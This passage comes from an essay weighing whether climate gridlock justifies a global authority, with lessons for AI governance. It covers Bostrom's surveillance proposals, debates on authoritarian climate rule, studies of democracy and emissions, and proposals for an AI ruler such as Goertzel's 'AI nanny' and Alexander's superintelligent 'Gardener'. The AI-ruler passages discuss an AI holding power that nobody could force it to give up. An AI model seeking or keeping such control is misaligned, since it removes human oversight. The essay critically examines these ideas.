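Chernobyl is a useful comparison because it was a real disaster, yet governments quickly agreed only on how to respond to accidents. Within five months they had adopted one convention that required early warning of nuclear accidents and another on emergency help. A convention on the safety of the power stations themselves took until 1994, and, much like the Paris Agreement, it relies on national reports and review by other countries, without penalties. The US–China channel resembles the early-warning convention, although it covers only two countries.

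The argument is also hard to prove wrong, because its supporters can always say that any incident that produced no treaty was too small. The ozone treaty is a partial counterexample, since governments signed it before the damage had visibly hurt many people. Scientists had found the Antarctic hole by then, so a frightening measurement may sometimes be enough to persuade governments without a disaster. An AI crisis would have to be bad enough to change governments' minds but mild enough to leave them able to negotiate, and the range between the two may be narrow.

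### What is familiar from the climate talks, and what is new

As in the climate talks, most AI pledges are voluntary, and the United States is reluctant to accept limits, with its politicians citing China as a reason. This time Xi has publicly asked for more safety coordination than Trump wants, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Coordination is easier for China to support while its best models are some months behind America's.

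Resistance from business has also returned, from a wider group than the coal and oil industries. According to Parekh, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, has spent the year opposing Amodei over China and freely available models. An AI slowdown could also threaten more people's savings at once than a coal phase-out ever did. Axios reports that about 40 per cent of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI. If a slowdown cut the value of those shares by a quarter, the whole market would fall by about 10 per cent.

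Unusually, some of the leading AI companies are asking for limits. Before Kyoto, the fossil fuel industry mostly lobbied against them. In 2015, though, six European oil companies, including BP and Shell, asked governments to put a price on carbon. They also sold a great deal of natural gas, which a carbon price favours over coal. Governments never agreed on a global price, and the companies went on producing oil. Amodei's speed limit would affect Anthropic's own best models more directly than a carbon price affected BP, which makes his request more credible. So far, though, it has changed the law as little as the oil companies' request did.

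The record is also very short. By December 2026, two and a half years had passed since the companies signed their pledges in Seoul. At the same point after the 1992 Rio summit, the members of the climate convention had not yet held their first conference.

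## Does climate gridlock support handing decisions to a global authority?

Climate gridlock is a weaker argument for a global authority than it first seems. Governments have so far coordinated on AI much as they have on the climate, mostly through promises that nobody can enforce, so some writers want a global authority that could force everyone to cooperate. Such an authority could end free riding, but it would also decide who pays, so countries would have good reason to fight over who runs it. They would also have to agree to create it, unless somebody imposed it on them.

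### What Bostrom's remedy requires

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a world in which some future technology would otherwise devastate civilisation. People could stop developing technology, but he thinks a complete halt is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Changing what people want is difficult and would rarely be enough. He puts more hope in policing that stops almost every dangerous individual in advance, and in global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they would gain by refusing. The world has neither, which is much of what he means by the "semi-anarchic default condition".

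The policing Bostrom describes could be extreme. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. Climate policy doesn't need this surveillance, since governments can penalise polluters afterwards, but it lacks power over states. Bostrom would limit that power to problems that could devastate civilisation, so his authority would not have to make states cooperate on anything else.

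The climate record gives only indirect support for handing decisions to a global authority. It shows that states can leave a shared problem unsolved for decades, but the case for such an authority also depends on a technology dangerous enough to justify it. Bostrom accepts that the case for stronger governance is only as strong as the probability that such a technology is coming.

He also concedes that better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority control private life. He adds that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might rule permanently, because no independent country would be left to show that another system worked better.

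Suppose the world faces a 10 per cent chance of devastation this century, and a global authority would cut it to 2 per cent. If permanent tyranny is half as bad as devastation, the authority does more harm than good once its chance of becoming a permanent tyranny passes 16 per cent. Climate gridlock may be a reason to raise the 10 per cent estimate, but it provides very little evidence about the chance of tyranny.

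### Putting democracy on hold

People who make this argument about climate usually want national governments that can overrule voters and industry, rather than a world government. In March 2010 the British scientist James Lovelock, known for his theory that the Earth regulates itself like an organism, told the Guardian that "it may be necessary to put democracy on hold for a while". He compared climate change to a major war and wanted a few trusted people in charge, according to openDemocracy. But he wanted them to be accountable, and said there was no alternative to democracy.

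Two years later Lovelock admitted that he had been "alarmist" about the climate, according to a news report listed on his website's *In the media* page. Any government that had suspended elections on his advice would then have had to decide whether to give up its powers.

The political theorist Ross Mittiga makes a more careful case in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (2021), which distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy. A government gains *foundational legitimacy* by keeping people safe and *contingent legitimacy* by using power in ways people find acceptable, which today mostly means respecting democracy and individual rights. A government can normally do both, but in an emergency they may conflict. Mittiga argues that safety should then come first, as it did when democracies restricted movement during the Covid pandemic.

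Mittiga argues that climate change is a graver threat than Covid. Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax, and protesters in France fought higher fuel taxes. In his view, if democratic rules prevent the necessary cuts, governments may have to suspend some of them to remain legitimate. He calls this a warning and not an endorsement, since governments that act early enough will never face the choice.

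The *Journal of Democracy* published a debate on these ideas in January 2025. In *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* (2025), Nomi Claire Lazar and Jeremy Wallace object that emergency powers are for sudden, temporary events that leave no time to pass laws. Climate change will last for generations, so governments have time to legislate. They also note that no state could call authoritarian climate rule necessary unless the other major states adopted it too, because one country's cuts would not solve the problem.

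Even if climate activists could choose a dictator, Lazar and Wallace doubt that the dictator would stay in power. Rivals with different ideas about saving the planet would try to take over, and without elections they would have to do it by force. A ruler who silences critics also hears less about which policies are failing.

Mittiga (2025), in *How to Confront No Ordinary Danger*, replies with an imaginary asteroid that will probably hit the Earth late this century. He argues that this would surely be an emergency, even though it is not sudden and would take decades to deal with. The example is a good answer to their definition of an emergency, but it does less to show that suspending democracy in one country would help. Mittiga accepts emergency powers only if they are necessary, have a reasonable chance of working and go no further than the problem requires. He would prefer citizens' assemblies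 with legal authority, ideally chosen by lot.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. In *A Reply to Our Critics* (2025), Lazar and Wallace deny that they are defending the status quo, though they maintain that some people do favour authoritarian climate rule. Wallace (2025), in *Can democracy solve the climate crisis?*, adds that authoritarian governments face political constraints too. China may build power lines faster than the United States, but putting thousands of coal miners out of work is not much easier there.

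### Do autocracies cut emissions?

Lazar and Wallace say that democracies have the better climate record, while Mittiga says the research favours neither system. *Exploring the democracy-climate nexus* (Lindvall and Karlsson, 2024), a review of 72 studies, supports part of each view. Democracies tend to adopt more climate laws and policies, but the evidence that they cut carbon dioxide more is weak. Growth, inequality, energy sources and corruption influence climate performance much more than the level of democracy. None of the studies found that autocracies do better.

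Comparing democracies with autocracies can mislead, because the two groups also differ in wealth and much else. It is more useful to examine what happens when a country becomes less democratic. In *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy?*, Bernauer and Böhmelt (2025) searched data on 160 countries from 1991 to 2022 for falls of at least 0.1 on a democracy index that runs from 0 to 1. They estimated what would have happened without these declines using data from countries and years that had none.

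After a decline in democracy, countries had about 2 per cent more climate policies than expected, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Their emissions per person were about 0.5 per cent higher, with a margin of about 1 point. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero. The study counts the policies governments adopt but doesn't record when they weaken or repeal them, and emissions respond slowly to politics. But if weakening voters' control usually made emissions cuts much easier, some sign of it should have appeared.

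The evidence on moves toward democracy is no more decisive. *Democracy, electoral systems and emissions* finds that democracies emit less than other countries, but that a country that becomes more democratic does not see the same benefit. *The diverse impacts of democracy on greenhouse gas emissions* (2025) covers more than 150 countries and finds that direct popular voting is particularly effective at reducing emissions, which counts against the view that voters are the obstacle.

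Supporters of authoritarian climate rule could reply that few of these rulers cared about the climate. When asked in 2003 about signing the Kyoto Protocol, for example, Vladimir Putin suggested that Russians might "spend less on fur coats" in a warmer climate. But rulers have their own reasons not to care. Oil money pays for the police, handouts and favours that keep a ruler in power, so a ruler who gives it up takes a personal risk. *The Fossil-Fueled Roots of Climate Inaction in Authoritarian Regimes* (Kakenmaster, 2024) examined 108 countries under authoritarian rule between 1990 and 2021 and found that oil and gas income raised their emissions, but by less where other institutions could restrain the leader.

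China is the best example in favour of central authority. Shen (2024), in *Can Autocracy Handle Climate Change?*, accepts that a centralised government can adopt sound climate policies quickly if its leaders make them a priority. Enforcement is harder, because citizens and campaigners who might report violations fear the consequences, so China sends inspectors instead. In the first wave of central environmental inspections, 29,000 companies were penalised and 1,527 people were detained. These campaigns have improved compliance with pollution rules, but in China's carbon market, some contractors that were supposed to check companies' emissions data knowingly helped to falsify it.

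The 13 authoritarian countries Shen examined produced about 28 per cent of global emissions in 2000 and 45 per cent in 2020, mainly because of China's growth. The increase reflects industrial development more than dictatorship, and Shen also thinks that a country's level of development affects results more than its type of government. But the enforcement problem would get worse under a world authority, which would depend on local officials in almost 200 countries to report honestly.

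Hafner-Burton, Mildenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Confronting Our Common Enemy*, also doubt that the type of government is the main constraint. Industries that profit from carbon can capture policy in both democracies and autocracies, sometimes to a very similar degree.

### Putting a machine in charge

Some writers hope that an artificial ruler would escape these human weaknesses. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander gives the best-known version of this hope in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He uses Moloch, the name of an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, for any competition that forces people to give up things they value.

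One of his examples is a lake with 1,000 identical fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste reduces every farm's earnings by $1, so when all of them pollute, they earn nothing. If every farm runs a filter that costs $300 a month, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches off his filter earns $999, while the others drop to $699. Every farmer has the same incentive, so they all switch off their filters and end up earning nothing again.

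Alexander doubts that a strict government in one country could escape such traps, because it would probably lose to foreign rivals that competed without restraint. He wants a "Gardener" with power over everything, and hopes a superintelligent AI that shares human values could fill that role.

The example of farms sharing a lake illustrates free riding well, but it is a poor model of climate politics. The farms are identical, so nobody argues about who should pay for the filters. The new rules also wouldn't close any farmer's business, whereas climate rules would close coal mines. An AI that understood the problem perfectly would still need instructions about whether India or the United States should pay more, and people would disagree about what to tell it.

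A reply on the blog Nintil argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume complete selfishness, when 95 per cent would be more realistic. In Barrett's treaty model, if each of 190 equal countries values a benefit to another country at 5 per cent of the same benefit to itself, each abates about 10 units instead of 1. Together they achieve far more than the stable treaty of three selfish countries, but less than 6 per cent of what full cooperation would achieve.

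The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a more limited ruler in a 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* The singularity is a point at which AI improves so fast that people can no longer predict or control what follows. Goertzel's nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with worldwide surveillance and an army of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies, including stronger AI, avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose, and hand over control within 200 years.

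Goertzel offered the AI nanny as an option worth considering, without claiming that it was certainly wise. Its time limit and respect for majorities address some worries about permanent tyranny, but only if its builders get its goals right, because nobody could force it to give up control on time. Protecting the world from uncontrollable AI this way would also require the builders to control a powerful AI themselves.

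In *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty* (2021), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh imagines an AI with absolute power to save the planet from climate change, whether by force or by quietly steering people's choices. The title refers to Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which argued that people should submit to an all-powerful ruler in return for safety. Coeckelbergh rejects AI rule, but he also thinks that defining freedom simply as being left alone is not a good alternative, since people left alone may wreck the climate. He favours a broader idea of freedom that includes shaping a shared future with others. This helps explain what would be wrong with AI rule even if it cut emissions, but it does not provide a way to stop states from free riding.

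### From who pays to who rules

Barrett's ten-country model can also show what an authority might do. An authority that cared equally about all ten countries would order each to abate 10 units, and free riding would end. If six countries that cared only about themselves controlled the authority, and it could order any country to abate up to 20 units, they would abate 6 units each and order the other four to abate 20 each.

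| | Each of the six gets | Each of the other four gets | All ten together get |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authority | 9.5 | 9.5 | 95 |
| Authority that serves everyone | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| Authority run by the six | 98 | −84 | 252 |

When the six rule, the world as a whole does better than with no authority, but four countries do far worse. A country gains 40.5 when everyone moves from no cooperation to full cooperation, but it gains 182 from being among the rulers instead of the ruled. The conflict over who pays would become a conflict over who controls the authority, and countries would have more to gain or lose.

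A rule that every country must make the same cut would protect the four, because the six would then choose 10 units for everybody. But real countries differ, and they have argued since 1992 about whether a fair share depends on population, wealth or past emissions. Whoever interpreted the rule could shift enormous costs from one country to another. Fossil fuel companies would also have one authority to lobby instead of almost 200 governments.

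The UN Security Council is the nearest thing to a global authority today, and it can impose sanctions that bind every UN member. Its founders secured their own position by giving five countries a veto. In December 2021, Russia used its veto to block a resolution that would have treated climate change as a security risk, even though the resolution did not require anyone to cut emissions.

### One agreement instead of many

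Governments that can't agree to cut emissions would probably not agree to create a global authority that could impose any target it liked. If they did agree to create one, they would have solved a very large coordination problem without it.

Defenders can reply that one agreement may be easier to reach than many. A treaty without an enforcer works only if every member stays willing to contribute year after year, while an authority needs their consent only once. Suppose the ten countries agree that the authority will start only if all of them sign. A country that refuses then loses the benefits of cooperation, so signing is best as long as the others sign, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

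The weak point is the threat to abandon the plan if anyone refuses. As with Barrett's treaties, the other nine would do better to go ahead without the holdout, so each country might refuse and hope the rest continue. But the nine could make the holdout join with a large enough tariff, as in Nordhaus's climate club.

Something like this happened in the United States, where states that did not reliably pay their share agreed to a central government that could compel payment. Under the country's first constitution, Congress could ask the 13 states for money but could not tax them, and they paid much less than it asked for. Rhode Island was able to block a tax on imports in 1782 because any such change needed every state's consent. The constitution drafted in 1787 gave Congress the power to tax and took effect once nine states had ratified it. Rhode Island joined only in 1790, after the Senate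 had voted to cut off trade with it.

This is probably the defenders' best precedent, but those states were few, had just fought a war together and mostly shared a language. They also had to settle who would control the new government, which they did partly by giving every state two senators and slave states extra seats in the House. Eleven states later tried to leave, and more than 600,000 people died in the war that kept them in the union.

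Governments might also be more cautious if they knew they could not leave. The students in Gallier and colleagues' experiment gave less at the start when they could not lower their contributions later. And if governments need decades to negotiate an ordinary treaty, as Bostrom fears, they would probably need longer to negotiate a world authority. He would reply that they should therefore start before the danger is clear, but governments have the least reason to agree then.

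Bostrom notes that a single superpower could in theory serve his limited purpose if it became dominant enough to impose a solution in a dire emergency, without other countries' agreement. But a race for that position could cause the kind of war that he wants an authority to prevent. The winner would also be free to shift the burden onto others, like the six countries in the model. The most likely candidates are the United States and China, the two largest emitters, and neither has shown much interest in cutting its own emissions deeply.

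A narrower authority would be easier to create. Members of the ozone treaty let a two-thirds majority bring forward deadlines for all of them, and EU countries agreed to a carbon market in which companies can be fined. Governments accepted these powers because they knew roughly what they would have to do. But even an authority that controlled only carbon emissions would have a say in how almost everyone heats their home, travels and earns a living.
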